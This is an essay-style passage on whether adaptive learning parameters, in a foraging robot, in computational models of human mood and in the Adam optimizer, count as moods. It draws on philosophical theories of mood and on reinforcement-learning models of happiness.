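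But m doesn't monitor energy. A fully charged robot has a high m if it has just had a run of disappointments. A robot with a nearly flat battery has an m close to 0 if it is at sites it already values at zero, because it expects to find nothing there. On Wong's theory, the second robot should be the one in a bad mood.

In *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy*, McGuire objects that a single comparison between energy and demand can't explain why people become anxious at some times, irritable at others and contented at others. McGuire suggests counting mental fatigue and depleted self-control as low energy, but thinks this wouldn't be enough, and so proposes borrowing several dimensions from theories of emotion, such as whether events help or hinder a person's goals, how much control the person has and how well they can cope.

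This objection also applies to m, because states described by a single number can differ only in degree. An engineer could add a second variable that tracks how much the robot's choices affect its outcomes. Avoidable bad surprises would then produce a different state from unavoidable ones. The engineer would still be choosing to call one state "irritable" and the other "anxious", just as Shi and von Haugwitz chose their labels.

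### Moods as dispositions

Another view is that moods are diffuse because they are about everything. Robert Solomon, for example, held that a mood is an emotion directed at the world as a whole. Grzankowski and Textor reply that emotions can have very wide targets without becoming moods. Someone can be angry with everyone at a meeting, or with people in general, and still have an ordinary episode of anger, with a pounding heart and shouting. They also imagine a world that contains only Fido, Ruff and one person, who hates both of them and himself. He hates everything that exists, but it does not follow that he is in a bad mood.

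They instead compare moods with superglue. Superglue can stick to almost anything, but no one thinks it represents the things it sticks to. Similarly, John, who has drunk a lot of champagne, is ready to find almost anything funny, even when he is sitting in a dark room with nothing to laugh at. On the version they find most attractive, being in an angry mood means temporarily having some property that makes it easily possible for you to feel anger at the things you encounter.

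This view can explain why people in a bad mood seem to go looking for trouble. Grzankowski and Textor take the example from Alexander Shand, who in 1914 described an ill-tempered man who complains about his dinner and, when shown that it is fine, complains about something else. The man's search for something to complain about would be unnecessary if he were already angry at everything, but it makes more sense if he only has a disposition to be angry, just as someone with a skill tends to look for chances to use it.

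The robot's m has the form of such a disposition. When m is high, the robot is ready to revise any site's estimate sharply, even while it sits in its dock. But m disposes the robot to make larger revisions and more random choices, and neither of these is an emotion. If a mood is a disposition to have emotions, neither superglue nor a robot without emotions can have moods, however readily they respond to whatever comes along.

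The robot might more easily count as having moods on other versions of the view. Some philosophers take moods to be dispositions to pay attention to certain features of the world, or to activate certain beliefs. Grzankowski and Textor instead take them to be dispositions to have emotions, because they think people in a bad mood judge things harshly as a result of their emotional responses, and not the other way round. They give little argument for this order, and say that their case against the rival accounts doesn't depend on it. If they are wrong about the order, a machine could have moods before it had any emotions.

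In *Mood Experience*, Siemer (2009) defends one such version, on which moods are temporary dispositions to make particular kinds of appraisals. An appraisal is an evaluation of what is happening, for example as an insult or a threat. The robot's value estimates are evaluations of a sort, but m doesn't favour low ones over high ones.

A revised robot would fit Siemer's account better. In the previous section, a variable that sped up learning only from bad outcomes made the robot undervalue one site. If m worked that way everywhere, the robot would undervalue every site that sometimes gives bad outcomes, which looks much like gloom. However, Siemer describes emotion-relevant appraisals, and in this robot a low estimate leads only to fewer visits. Calling that estimate emotion-relevant relies on a comparison with animals, in which a similar evaluation might lead to fear or sadness.

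Dispositional accounts also have trouble with people who are easily angered but aren't in a bad mood. Grzankowski and Textor mention Tony, who has a spiteful character, and Harriet, whose illness makes her easily angered by anything. They suggest the difference may lie in how moods come and go, since a cup of hot chocolate might end a grumpy mood but wouldn't have reformed Scrooge. The original m fits this suggestion because ordinary outcomes bring it back down. If a fault kept it at 1 permanently, the robot would be more like Harriet.

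The most common objection to these accounts is that moods feel like something and dispositions don't. Christine Tappolet argues that people can feel the emotions a disposition leads to, but not the disposition itself. Grzankowski and Textor answer with the example of someone straining to open a jar of jam. The hand is disposed to turn as soon as the lid gives way, and being in that state feels like something. In the same way, a person can feel ready to explode without exploding. This is a good reply for human moods, but it shows only that some dispositions are felt, and gives no reason to think that the robot's disposition is one of them.

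### Content fixed by function

Price thinks moods have content, although they aren't about any particular thing, and treats irritability and apprehension as states of vigilance. An irritable person is on the lookout for slights, notices them sooner and reacts to them more strongly, which could be useful among people who are likely to give offence. Anger helps someone deal with an offence that has happened, whereas irritability, if Price is right, adapts them to surroundings in which an offence has become more likely.

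To get from this function to content, Price uses a theory developed by Ruth Millikan. A type of state has content if it meets two conditions:

1. The mechanism that produces it has the function of bringing about a certain response whenever some condition C holds.
2. States of this type normally carry the information that C holds.

Both conditions are easier to meet than they sound. A state S carries the information that C holds if C does hold and is more probable given S than it would be otherwise:

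P(C | S) > P(C)

"Normally" here refers to the past occasions when states of this type did something useful that helps explain why the mechanism still exists, even if those occasions were not the usual case. Pain meets both conditions, because it normally indicates an injury and its mechanism has the function of making the animal protect itself. Irritability might too. Its content would be roughly that people are more likely than usual to behave offensively in the near future. If Annie is irritable only because she has drunk too much coffee, her mood has the same content but is mistaken.

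The parameter m could carry information, because its update rule makes it a running average of how often recent outcomes have been bad surprises. Suppose one day in ten is lean, and half of all visits are bad surprises on lean days, compared with a tenth on other days. If nothing is known about the day, the chance that the next visit will be a bad surprise is 14%. But m settles at around 0.5 on lean days and 0.1 on other days, so when m is at 0.5, the day is almost certainly lean and the chance is close to 50%.

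Whether m has the right kind of function depends on its history. If an engineer added m this morning, it has not yet helped any robot. But if engineers kept m through several generations of robots because those with it coped better with bad days, its past benefits explain why it is still there, as they must on Price's account. Two robots with identical programs could therefore differ in whether m has any content. This is odd, but it follows from any theory that bases content on history.

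On Price's account, the content depends on the condition the response is for. A higher learning rate and temperature help when the sites have changed and the old estimates are wrong. They don't help when food is scarce and the robot's estimates already reflect that, and m would be low in that case anyway, because the food found would not fall short of the estimates. The content of the original robot's m is therefore closer to "the estimates are out of date here" than to "losses are likely here".

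For m to mean that losses are likely, it would have to cause something that helps against losses. An engineer could make m rise after every empty visit, expected or not, and have the robot take on extra charge before each trip when m is high. If later designs kept this arrangement because it prevented robots from getting stranded, m would satisfy both of Price's conditions with the content "losses are likely here". m wouldn't need to store a location, because "here" would mean wherever the robot was, as when someone says "it's raining" without naming a place.

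This would also allow m to be wrong. If the robot leaves a bad area for a reliable one while m is still at 0.65, m would be a false alarm, like Annie's irritability after too much coffee. On Lormand's or Sizer's view, m would just be a setting that no longer suits the conditions, since it would have nothing to be wrong about.

However, Price accepts that even the simple visual signal that triggers an eye blink has this kind of content. Meeting the two conditions would make m a signal. But moods as Price describes them also make particular emotions easier to trigger, involve mild bodily changes and usually come with feelings, and the robot has none of these features.

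To count as a mood, a parameter shift must also have the right function. In *Low Mood*, Turner (2023) argues that low mood exists to limit the resources an animal uses when circumstances are unpromising. In *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, Turner (2024) defends this theory against two rivals, which explain low mood by disease and by social risk. If Turner is right, the original m doesn't have the function of low mood, because after a bad run it makes the robot explore more rather than use fewer resources. A variable that kept the robot in its dock after a bad run would fit that function better.

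Grzankowski and Textor criticize Price's theory by pointing out that nostalgia concerns the past, not what is likely to happen next. But Price claims to explain only irritability and apprehension, and leaves open whether every mood concerns the future. Kos objects in *'Fearish' Moods* that apprehension narrows attention to the most obvious threat and so leaves people more exposed to others. Price can answer that a mood needs to have helped only some of the time, and that a mechanism built to avoid missing threats can be expected to give many false alarms.

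Kos's other, more serious objection is to Price's distinction between an apprehensive mood and fear without an object. Dannie, for example, has such a fear when she wakes at night in a panic she cannot explain. In Price's view, her fear gives her an urge to act, whereas an apprehensive person is only poised to flee. Kos replies that an apprehensive mood can make someone want to get away without giving them any idea where to go. If that is right, moods and objectless emotions are harder to tell apart than Price thinks. The original m, which makes choices more random without giving the robot a new goal, fits Price's description of a mood but not Kos's.

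### Unknown objects and free-floating properties

Mauro Rossi accepts that moods have objects but argues that these objects are undetermined, meaning that the person can't identify them. The idea makes sense in perception, since someone can hear a rustling without knowing what is making it. Grzankowski and Textor object that emotions can also have objects the person can't identify. In an example they borrow from Anthony Kenny, someone wakes with a sense of dread and only later remembers a dangerous task to be done that day. The dread was fear even before the person remembered the task. Rossi could reply that it was a mood until then. But the reverse case is also awkward for his account, since someone in an irritable mood often knows exactly what is annoying them, such as a latte without enough froth.

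The original robot has no undetermined object, because nothing it stores represents an unknown source of its losses. But one design in the previous section logged where each bad surprise happened. If that log recorded a bad surprise and left the location blank, the robot would have a record of something bad at an unknown place, which would fit Rossi's description better than m does.

Mendelovici (2013), in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, argues that undirected moods have content but no object. On this view, fear of a dog represents the dog as having a property, scariness, and an undirected fearful mood represents the same property without attaching it to anything. Mendelovici compares emotions to highlighting a line of text, and undirected moods to the colour of the ink in the pen. The shared component would explain why an anxious mood feels so much like anxiety about an upcoming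 event.

Amy Kind objects that it is unclear what it would mean to represent a property on its own. If it means representing that something scary is around, then the scariness does belong to something, even if nobody knows what. Mendelovici replies that people can think of *cat* without thinking that anything is a cat. Kind also describes a father whose undirected happiness deepens as he rocks his newborn daughter to sleep, though it doesn't seem to him that he has started to represent a different property. Mendelovici answers that what he represents does change, much as it would if he thought of a cat and then of an octopus, without changing any claim about the world.

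To fit Mendelovici's account, the robot would need a single representation that can attach to a site on one occasion and to nothing on another. But it represents badness only in its value estimates, each of which belongs to a site. The controlling variable is a different kind of quantity and never becomes part of an estimate. The "afraid" vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude has a more suitable structure, because the same pattern can apply to a character in a story or to a user who has taken too much Tylenol. However, the vector mostly tracks the text at hand and does not persist. Mendelovici's theory is also about how moods feel, which the vector experiments didn't measure.

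### What an object's absence leaves out

Suppose a second robot has a variable, n, that rises after good surprises and affects the learning rate and temperature exactly as m does. If m and n are both 0.65 and the two robots have the same estimates, they will make their next choices with the same probabilities, and the same outcome will change their estimates by the same amount. So m is negative only because of what raises it, whereas irritability and elation have different effects.

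Philosophers disagree about whether moods must also feel like something. Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, argues that anyone who thinks felt character comes from representation should conclude that moods have none, because moods represent nothing. According to Cassaghi, only Lormand had previously denied explicitly that moods are felt. If moods aren't felt, the robot's lack of feeling doesn't count against its having them. But this is a minority view. Grzankowski and Textor think moods have their own felt character, and Wong allows that a purely functional theory may miss an essential part of them.

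Mitchell's *Affective Shifts* examines how moods turn into emotions and back. In one example, someone irritable at breakfast reads about an administrative mistake and becomes angry with the people responsible. In Mitchell's terms, the irritable mood "crystallises" into an emotion. Later that day a journal accepts the person's paper, and their joy "diffuses" into a mood of general optimism.

In these changes, the mood and the emotion are typically both positive or both negative. It would be strange to say, "I snapped at my partner because I'd been in a great mood all day." The mood and the emotion also belong to the same family. Mitchell cites studies in which irritability made people quicker to anger but not to fear or sadness, though all three emotions are unpleasant.

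Mitchell takes this as evidence that moods have content. On Mitchell's account, a mood presents a person's whole situation in a certain light, and an emotion presents a particular thing in a similar light. If a depressed mood were only an undirected bad feeling, it would be hard to explain why it develops into sadness more naturally than into fear, which also feels bad. Self-reports give this account some support. In a 1969 study by Joel Davitz, 42% of participants said that when they were depressed everything seemed useless, absurd or meaningless, and 66% associated cheerfulness and contentment with the world seeming basically good and beautiful. But such answers aren't conclusive. Grzankowski and Textor would say that someone who is annoyed by the alarm clock, then the coffee and then the shower will naturally conclude that everything is annoying, even if the mood itself represents nothing.

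Losses at one site make the robot quicker to lower its estimate of another after an empty visit, which looks something like these changes. But they also make it quicker to raise that estimate after an unexpected meal. In a person, this would be like an irritable mood that turned into delight as readily as into anger. The gloomier robot avoids this problem because it learns quickly only from bad outcomes. Its low estimates are always negative, but they are no more like fear than like sadness or anger.

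These differences still count against calling a parameter shift a mood, even though it has no object. Showing that it isn't an emotion doesn't make it a mood, because many other states also affect behaviour generally without being about anything. Spitefulness does, and it is a character trait. Tiredness does too, yet Price mentions it as one of the causes of Annie's irritable mood, not as a mood itself.

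## Do computational models of human mood treat it as a parameter setting?

Philosophers' accounts of mood rarely include equations, which makes them hard to compare directly with the foraging robot. Some psychologists and neuroscientists have written equations for human mood and fitted them to people's reports of how they feel. Their models use many of the same quantities as the robot, such as prediction errors and learning rates, so we can check which quantity represents mood in each model.

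### Happiness during a gambling game

Much of this work builds on a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, whose design and results appear in Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*. Participants repeatedly chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and after every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge's team fitted this equation to the ratings:

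Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over every trial j up to the current trial t. If the person took the certain amount, CR is that amount. If the person gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payoff and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payoff minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term matters. γ is a forgetting factor here, though it usually denotes a discount factor. With γ at 0.6, a trial's influence on happiness falls to 60% of its initial size after one more trial and to about 8% after five.

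Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values, and this difference makes expectations matter. A gamble's payoff equals EV plus RPE, so if the weights were equal, happiness would depend only on recent winnings. With a larger weight on RPE, the same payoff produces less happiness in someone who expected more. The weights were positive on average in three laboratory experiments and in a smartphone version with 18,420 participants. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted the equation to other data, with an extra term for gradual drift, and again found a larger weight on prediction errors. The equation accounted for an average of 64% to 69% of the variation in ratings in three samples, and 47% in a clinical sample.

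In this equation, happiness is an output that summarises recent events, and no part of the model's learning or choosing depends on it. The game didn't require any learning either, since participants could see what each gamble offered. Rutledge's equation therefore describes what causes a mood but leaves open whether the mood has any effects.

### When mood changes what a reward is worth

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, looked for effects in the other direction. Their 56 participants played games with slot machines that paid 25 cents with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and had to learn by trial and error which machines paid more often. Between the first and second games, they watched a wheel of fortune spin, which the researchers had rigged so that half the participants won $7 and half lost $7. On a scale from −5 to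 5, the winners' mood then rose by 0.38 on average and the losers' fell by 0.97.

In a final test, participants chose between machines from different games that had the same odds. They did not see the results, so they had to rely on what they had already learned. Those who had scored high on a questionnaire about unstable mood preferred machines they had encountered after the wheel spin if they had won it, and machines from before the spin if they had lost. Low scorers showed no such bias. Brain scans of 25 participants showed a matching pattern in the striatum, an area that responds to prediction errors. Among high scorers, its response to a 25-cent reward grew after a win on the wheel and shrank after a loss.

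The wheel did not affect participants' explicit estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how good a payout seemed rather than how many payouts people remembered. The evidence is modest, though, because the bias in choices appeared in both groups Eldar and Niv tested (30 and 26 people) but was only borderline significant in each.

Their model adds mood to ordinary reinforcement learning. If r is the reward, v the estimate and m the mood, then:

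δ = r·f^m − v

v ← v + η₁δ

h ← h + η₂(δ − h)

The quantity h is a running average of recent prediction errors, and m is h compressed into the range from −1 to 1. The constant f controls how strongly mood affects the perceived value of rewards. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 counts as 12 in the best possible mood and as 8.3 in the worst.

Eldar and Niv simulated 500 encounters with the same reward of 10. With f at 1, the estimate settled at 10 and mood returned to neutral. With f at 1.2, neither settled. In a good mood, the agent learned to expect more than 10, so it was disappointed and its mood turned bad. It then learned to expect too little, so the reward became a pleasant surprise and its mood turned good again.

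After a bad run, an unexpected reward raises the foraging robot's estimate more than usual, but raises the estimate in this model less than usual. When m is at 1, an unexpected meal worth 1 raises the robot's estimate for its poorer site from 0.5 to 0.75, instead of to 0.55. In Eldar and Niv's model, with a learning rate of 0.1, f at 1.2 and mood at its lowest, the same meal counts as only 0.83 and the estimate rises to 0.53. The weaker striatal response after a loss fits Eldar and Niv's model. So does research cited by Eldar and colleagues, which found that rewards have less effect on later choices when mood is depressed. Lower valuation of rewards explains that finding better than a lower learning rate does.

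A change in temperature does not explain the results either. Eldar and Niv estimated how random each person's choices were before and after the wheel, and the effects remained when they accounted for this. But they acknowledge that mood itself might not cause the bias. A big win could improve someone's mood and also, separately, make later rewards seem larger.

### Mood as momentum

It is not obvious why a mechanism that distorts rewards would be useful. Eldar and colleagues suggest that it helps when rewards in different places change together. If rain makes all the trees in a valley bear more fruit, an ordinary learner has to discover the improvement separately at each tree. A better learner would take the first few pleasant surprises as a sign that other trees have improved too. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood does this job by tracking the average of recent prediction errors and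 adding a bonus to each new reward:

m ← m + η₂((r − v) − m)

v ← v + η₁(f·m + r − v)

Here f scales the bonus. Suppose an animal expects one fruit from each tree, both learning rates are 0.2, and f is 1. It finds two fruits at each of the first four trees, so each visit produces a prediction error of 1 and m rises to about 0.59. The table shows how much its estimate changes for the fifth tree, depending on how many fruits it finds there. For comparison, the table also shows the change with no mood and with a learning rate raised to 0.32.

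| Fruits at the fifth tree | No mood, learning rate 0.2 | No mood, learning rate 0.32 | Mood as momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

As long as the surprises continue in the same direction, a good mood looks exactly like a higher learning rate. But when the animal finds just what it expected, a good mood still raises the estimate, whereas the learning rate has no effect because it multiplies a prediction error of zero. When the fifth tree is empty, a good mood makes the estimate fall less, while a higher learning rate makes it fall more. No single learning rate could produce all three numbers in the last column.

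The same mechanism helps if rewards have a trend over time. More fruit this week may mean that spring is coming and next week will bring still more, so an animal whose estimates run slightly ahead of the evidence will catch up sooner. This is why Eldar and colleagues describe mood as a representation of momentum. On their account, mood is about whether things in general are getting better or worse. It can also be mistaken, since they allow that a mood can reflect momentum where there is none, as might happen to a gambler on a lucky streak. The robot's m is a poorer guide to trends, because it records bad surprises but treats good ones like expected outcomes.

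If mood is an average of recent prediction errors, as the proposal says, then the gloomier robot, which learns quickly only from bad outcomes, is oddly in a permanently good mood. Its estimate for a site that provides a meal on half of all visits hovers around 0.17 instead of 0.5, so its average prediction error there is +0.33, meaning that outcomes are on average better than it expects.

Eldar and colleagues make the same kind of argument about people. They suggest that some depression may come from learning too slowly from bad outcomes, which leaves people with overly optimistic expectations and constant disappointment. For example, if someone's learning rate is 0.2 after good outcomes and 0.1 after bad ones, their estimate for the same site will hover around 0.67, and their average prediction error will be −0.17. Conversely, most people are fairly cheerful and dislike risk, which could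 mean that they learn faster from bad outcomes. This is speculative, but it shows that a hyperparameter can cause mood in these models, and that the setting that makes an agent pessimistic need not put it in a bad mood.

### Mood as integrated advantage

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, replace the prediction error with a quantity called the advantage. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation in which the agent takes it:

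A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value of a situation is the average value of the actions the agent might take there, weighted by how often it takes each one. The calm foraging robot picks its better site, worth 1.0, 88% of the time and its poorer site, worth 0.5, the other 12%, so its situation is worth 0.94. Going to the better site therefore has an advantage of 0.06, and going to the poorer one −0.44. If the estimates are accurate, an action's average prediction error equals its advantage, so the new model is closely related to the older ones.

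Bennett and colleagues define the valence of mood as a leaky integral of recent advantages, which means a running total that drains away over time. Their argument for why an animal would keep such a total comes from the mathematics of optimization. Many learning systems adjust their behaviour directly. If θ stands for all the numbers that determine how likely each action is, and g for the direction in which those numbers must move to make the latest action more likely, then a simple rule is:

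θ ← θ + ηA·g

An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Individual outcomes are noisy, however, so successive adjustments often pull in different directions. Engineers commonly deal with this by adding momentum, which makes each adjustment include a fading total of the earlier ones:

u ← λu + A·g

θ ← θ + ηu

Adjustments that agree build up in u, while those that disagree cancel out. The drawback is that u needs a separate entry for every number in θ. Adam, the standard training algorithm mentioned earlier, stores a running average of this kind for every weight in a network. But if the agent has been doing roughly the same thing for a while, g will have stayed roughly the same too, and it can move outside the sum:

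u ≈ (A₀ + λA₁ + λ²A₂ + …)·g

A₀ is the latest advantage, A₁ the one before it, and so on. The part in brackets is a single number with the form that Bennett and colleagues give to mood. An agent in a good mood therefore strengthens its current behavior more than the latest outcome alone would justify. The approximation gets worse when the agent switches between unrelated activities, because success at one then strengthens its habits in another. People's moods seem to have the same fault, as when a win on a wheel of fortune makes a slot machine seem better than it is.

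Bennett and colleagues show that their model can explain several known effects on mood more neatly than a simple average of prediction errors does. One is the effect of learning about missed alternatives. Suppose the robot gets exactly the meal it expected at one site, then finds out that the other site was offering three times as much. Its prediction error for the meal is zero, but the value of its situation has gone up, so the advantage of what it did is now negative, which in a person would be regret. Another known effect is that a bad result feels worse after an unusual action than after a habitual one. The value of a situation depends mostly on what the agent usually does there, so a habitual action's advantage can be far below zero only if the situation has much better alternatives.

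In *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making* (2025), Chelu and a co-author have since tested a related idea in artificial agents. They added a mood-like momentum term to the rule by which an agent updates its behaviour. Their analysis shows that the term reduces the number of steps needed to reach the best behaviour. In simulations, it helped most where rewards were many steps away and few routes connected one situation to another. The benefit lasted until the agent's value estimates became too inaccurate. These results support the claim that momentum is useful for learning, but they are weaker evidence that momentum is mood, since engineers used it for decades without connecting it to mood.

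The word "momentum" also means different things in the two proposals. For Eldar and colleagues, it is a trend in the world, and mood is an estimate of that trend. For Bennett and colleagues, it is the way a learner's past adjustments carry over into new ones. An agent could benefit from this second kind even in a world where rewards have no trend.

### The mood, its decay rate and its effects

In each of these models, mood is a variable that changes from moment to moment as events occur, not a learning rate or a temperature. Separate quantities determine how quickly it fades and how strongly it affects learning.

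| Model | What mood is | What sets how fast it fades | What mood changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutledge's team | weighted sum of recent payoffs, expectations and prediction errors | γ | nothing |
| Eldar and Niv | average of recent prediction errors | η₂ | how large rewards seem |
| Eldar and colleagues | average of recent prediction errors | η₂ | adds a bonus or penalty to rewards |
| Bennett and colleagues | fading total of recent advantages | λ | how far behaviour shifts |
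| Foraging robot | average of recent bad surprises (m) | the one-tenth step | learning rate and temperature |

The decay rate is a hyperparameter but not a mood, because someone whose bad moods last for days has a slow decay rate all the time, even on days when they are content. The strength of mood's influence is also a lasting feature of a person in these models. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* treats Eldar and Niv's f as a measure of mood stability, a personality trait.

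Eldar and Niv's model can still be described in terms of context-adapted hyperparameters. The model multiplies every reward by a factor, f^m, which governs how the agent learns and changes with the agent's recent history, so it meets the definition. Mood would then be the variable that sets this factor. This makes the model similar in structure to the robot, although mood controls the scale of rewards, which is not on Doya's list. In Rutledge's equation, mood does not control anything, so that model has no context-adapted hyperparameter.

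### Does mood follow the learning rate?

Real moods might be more closely tied to the learning rate than the models' equations suggest. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens et al., 2007) found that people learn faster when the chances of reward change often. *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments* (Browning et al., 2015) found that people with high trait anxiety make less of this adjustment when the outcomes are unpleasant. However, trait anxiety is a lasting tendency, not a passing mood, and having trouble changing a setting is different from being in a mood because a setting has changed.

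A more direct test is to raise people's learning rates and ask them how they feel. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, did this with 75 people, who bet on races between two cars. Each condition lasted 80 races. In the stable condition, one car had an 80% chance of winning throughout, while in the volatile condition, the better car switched every 20 races. Before each choice, participants saw the points on offer for each car, which varied at random, so they had to learn only which car was more likely to win. They rated their happiness every three or four races.

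The average learning rate nearly tripled, from 0.16 in the stable condition to 0.47 in the volatile one. At these rates, people's estimates reflected roughly the last six races in the stable condition and the last two in the volatile one. Happiness did not depend on fewer past races in the volatile condition, although it should have if mood used the same setting. The forgetting factor was 0.59 in the stable condition and 0.63 in the volatile one, a small difference that was opposite to the predicted direction and not statistically significant. People whose learning rate changed more showed no greater change in how long events affected their happiness (a correlation of −0.08). The forgetting factor was more like a personal characteristic, since people whose happiness depended on many past races in one condition tended to show the same pattern in the other.

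Surprises also did not affect happiness more strongly in people who learned faster. In the volatile condition, surprises affected learning much more but happiness slightly less. The size of the reward influenced people's choices but explained little about their happiness, which depended more on whether they had won and how likely a win had seemed. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness follows whatever is relevant to learning. But a simpler model that counted only wins and losses did about as well overall, so it is less certain that people's exact expectations matter, particularly in the volatile condition.

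Participants were less happy on average in the volatile condition, where they learned faster, than in the stable one (49.5 against 55.0 on a 100-point scale). This may be because they chose worse and won less often in the volatile condition, and those whose choices suffered more also tended to lose more happiness. It could also mean that a high learning rate is unpleasant or that bad moods raise the learning rate. People with more depressive symptoms were less happy in the volatile condition too, but their learning rates were no different from other people's.

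The experiment is a limited test of whether mood is a learning rate. Blain and Rutledge estimated one learning rate per person for each condition, so they cannot tell whether the rate rises briefly when someone's mood dips. They also told participants in advance which condition they were in, so some of the increase in the learning rate may reflect a deliberate strategy, which need not involve mood. The results still count against the simplest version of the claim, in which mood and learning share a single setting.

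### The weight of early events

All the models in the table assume that recent events affect mood more than older ones. Keren and colleagues (2021) questioned this in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*. They used three versions of a gambling game like Rutledge's. In the first, wins and losses came at random. The second had a block of good surprises, then a block of bad ones, then another of good ones. In the third, the program adjusted the size of the surprises to each person's reactions to move their mood as much as possible.

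In the model that Keren and colleagues propose, a person's expectation on each trial is the average of all previous outcomes, and mood depends on the accumulated expectations. Early outcomes therefore have more weight, because they enter more of the averages. The first outcome makes up all of the second trial's expectation, half of the third's and a third of the fourth's. If older expectations did not fade, the first outcome's total weight by the fourth trial would be 1.83, compared with 0.83 for the second outcome and 0.33 for the third. Recent outcomes still affect mood, because the model gives more weight to recent prediction errors than to older ones.

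Keren and colleagues tested how well the models predicted each person's next rating from their earlier ones. Their model predicted better than the standard one in all three versions of the game, and in adolescents with and without depression. The improvement was small when wins and losses were random, with a typical squared error of 0.0165 compared with 0.0171. It was larger in the version that adjusted to each person (0.0137 compared with 0.0160) and largest in depressed adolescents (0.0043 compared with 0.0072).

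If this is right, a single fading average like the robot's m is too simple to be a model of mood. After 50 ordinary outcomes, m retains only about half a percent of the effect of an early surprise. But mood in the new model is still a running summary of events, so the result does not turn it into a parameter setting. The result may even separate mood further from learning. Averaging everything so far amounts to the 1/t schedule, which suits only a stable world, whereas the participants in Blain and Rutledge's volatile condition chose cars as if only the last two or so races mattered. People may therefore keep one set of expectations for making choices and a slower one that affects how they feel, though neither study tested this.

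### Arousal and the learning rate

Arousal (how alert or activated someone is) may be more closely related to the learning rate than good or bad mood is. In *Rational regulation of learning dynamics by pupil-linked arousal systems* (Nassar et al., 2012), people predicted the next number in a noisy series that sometimes jumped to a new level. Pupil size, a common measure of arousal, helped predict how much each new number would change a person's next prediction. When the researchers altered pupil size by means unrelated to the task, the influence of new numbers also changed. The study concerned arousal, so it does not show whether people's reported mood changed along with their learning.

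Eldar and Niv measured pupil size as well as mood in their wheel of fortune experiment. After the wheel stopped, pupils were about 4% wider on average, with no significant difference between winners and losers, even though the two groups' moods had moved in opposite directions. If pupil size reflects a system that sets the learning rate, that system seems to respond to big events, whether good or bad. Such a system would match the robot's m better than mood does, since a high m makes the robot learn faster from both good and bad news.

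*What is in the feedback?* supports a similar conclusion. The researchers put people into a happy, sad or neutral mood and then gave them a learning task with uncertain rewards. The sad group reported feeling sad but did no worse at the task than the others. The researchers suggest that changing arousal might reveal effects on exploration better than changing whether people feel good or bad. However, the groups could still have had different learning rates, because a faster learner and a slower one can end up with similar scores.

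The newest work follows people outside the laboratory. APS's *Mood-As-Momentum* (2026), the programme of a symposium held that May by the Association for Psychological Science, describes a four-week study in which participants played learning games on their phones while portable sensors recorded their brain and heart activity. According to the speakers, periods of stronger learning from reward and punishment predict later changes in mood. The programme gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how strong the link is. A strong one would mean that learning settings and moods are more closely connected in daily life than they were in Blain and Rutledge's races. But if changes in learning come before changes in mood, the natural conclusion is that one helps to cause the other, which requires them to be different things.

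## Would the Adam optimizer count as having moods?

Engineers train neural networks with programs called optimizers, which decide how far to change each of a network's weights after every batch of examples. Many optimizers adjust their own step sizes in response to recent results, much as the foraging robot adjusts its learning rate after a run of bad surprises. If that kind of adjustment were enough for a mood, these optimizers would have moods too. This is the triviality objection:

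1. Suppose that any system that adapts a hyperparameter to its recent history has a mood.
2. Standard optimizers adapt hyperparameters to their recent history.
3. If the supposition is true, then standard optimizers have moods.
4. Standard optimizers do not have moods.
5. So the supposition is false, and adapting a hyperparameter to recent history is not enough for a mood.

*Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* (Shevlin, 2015) uses an argument of the same form against several theories of consciousness. If a theory holds that some mechanism is enough for consciousness, and a programmer can build that mechanism into a simple system that plainly isn't conscious, the theory is false.

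Few people would state the supposition about moods so bluntly, but Sizer's view that moods are general biases in the mind's machinery is close to it. Anyone who calls the robot's controlling variable, m, a mood just because it is lasting and general makes a similar assumption.

### How Adam works

Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, the optimizer that comes up most often in this argument. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists it among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning.

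Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For each weight w, the optimizer receives a gradient, g, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every weight against its gradient by a fixed multiple of g. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, both starting at zero. With the usual constants, they change like this after each batch:

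p ← 0.9p + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g²

The first is an average of recent gradients, often called momentum. The second is an average of their squares. Because both start at zero, they are too small at first, so Adam divides p by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and s by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where t is the number of updates so far. Without this correction, the first step would be about three times too large. Adam then uses the corrected averages to change the weight:

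w ← w − αp/√s

Here α is a fixed maximum for ordinary steps, with a suggested value of 0.001. (The full formula also adds a tiny number to √s to avoid dividing by zero.) If every gradient were 100 times larger, p and √s would be too, and the step would stay the same. The size of the step therefore depends mainly on whether recent gradients agree.

If the gradient is the same every time, p equals g and √s equals the size of g, so the weight moves by a full step of α. If the gradient instead keeps its size but alternates in sign, s stays the same because the squared gradient doesn't change, but p settles into flipping between two small values of opposite sign. If x is their size as a fraction of the gradient's, the update rule gives x = 0.1 − 0.9x, so x = 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. The weight then moves by about 5% of a full step each time.

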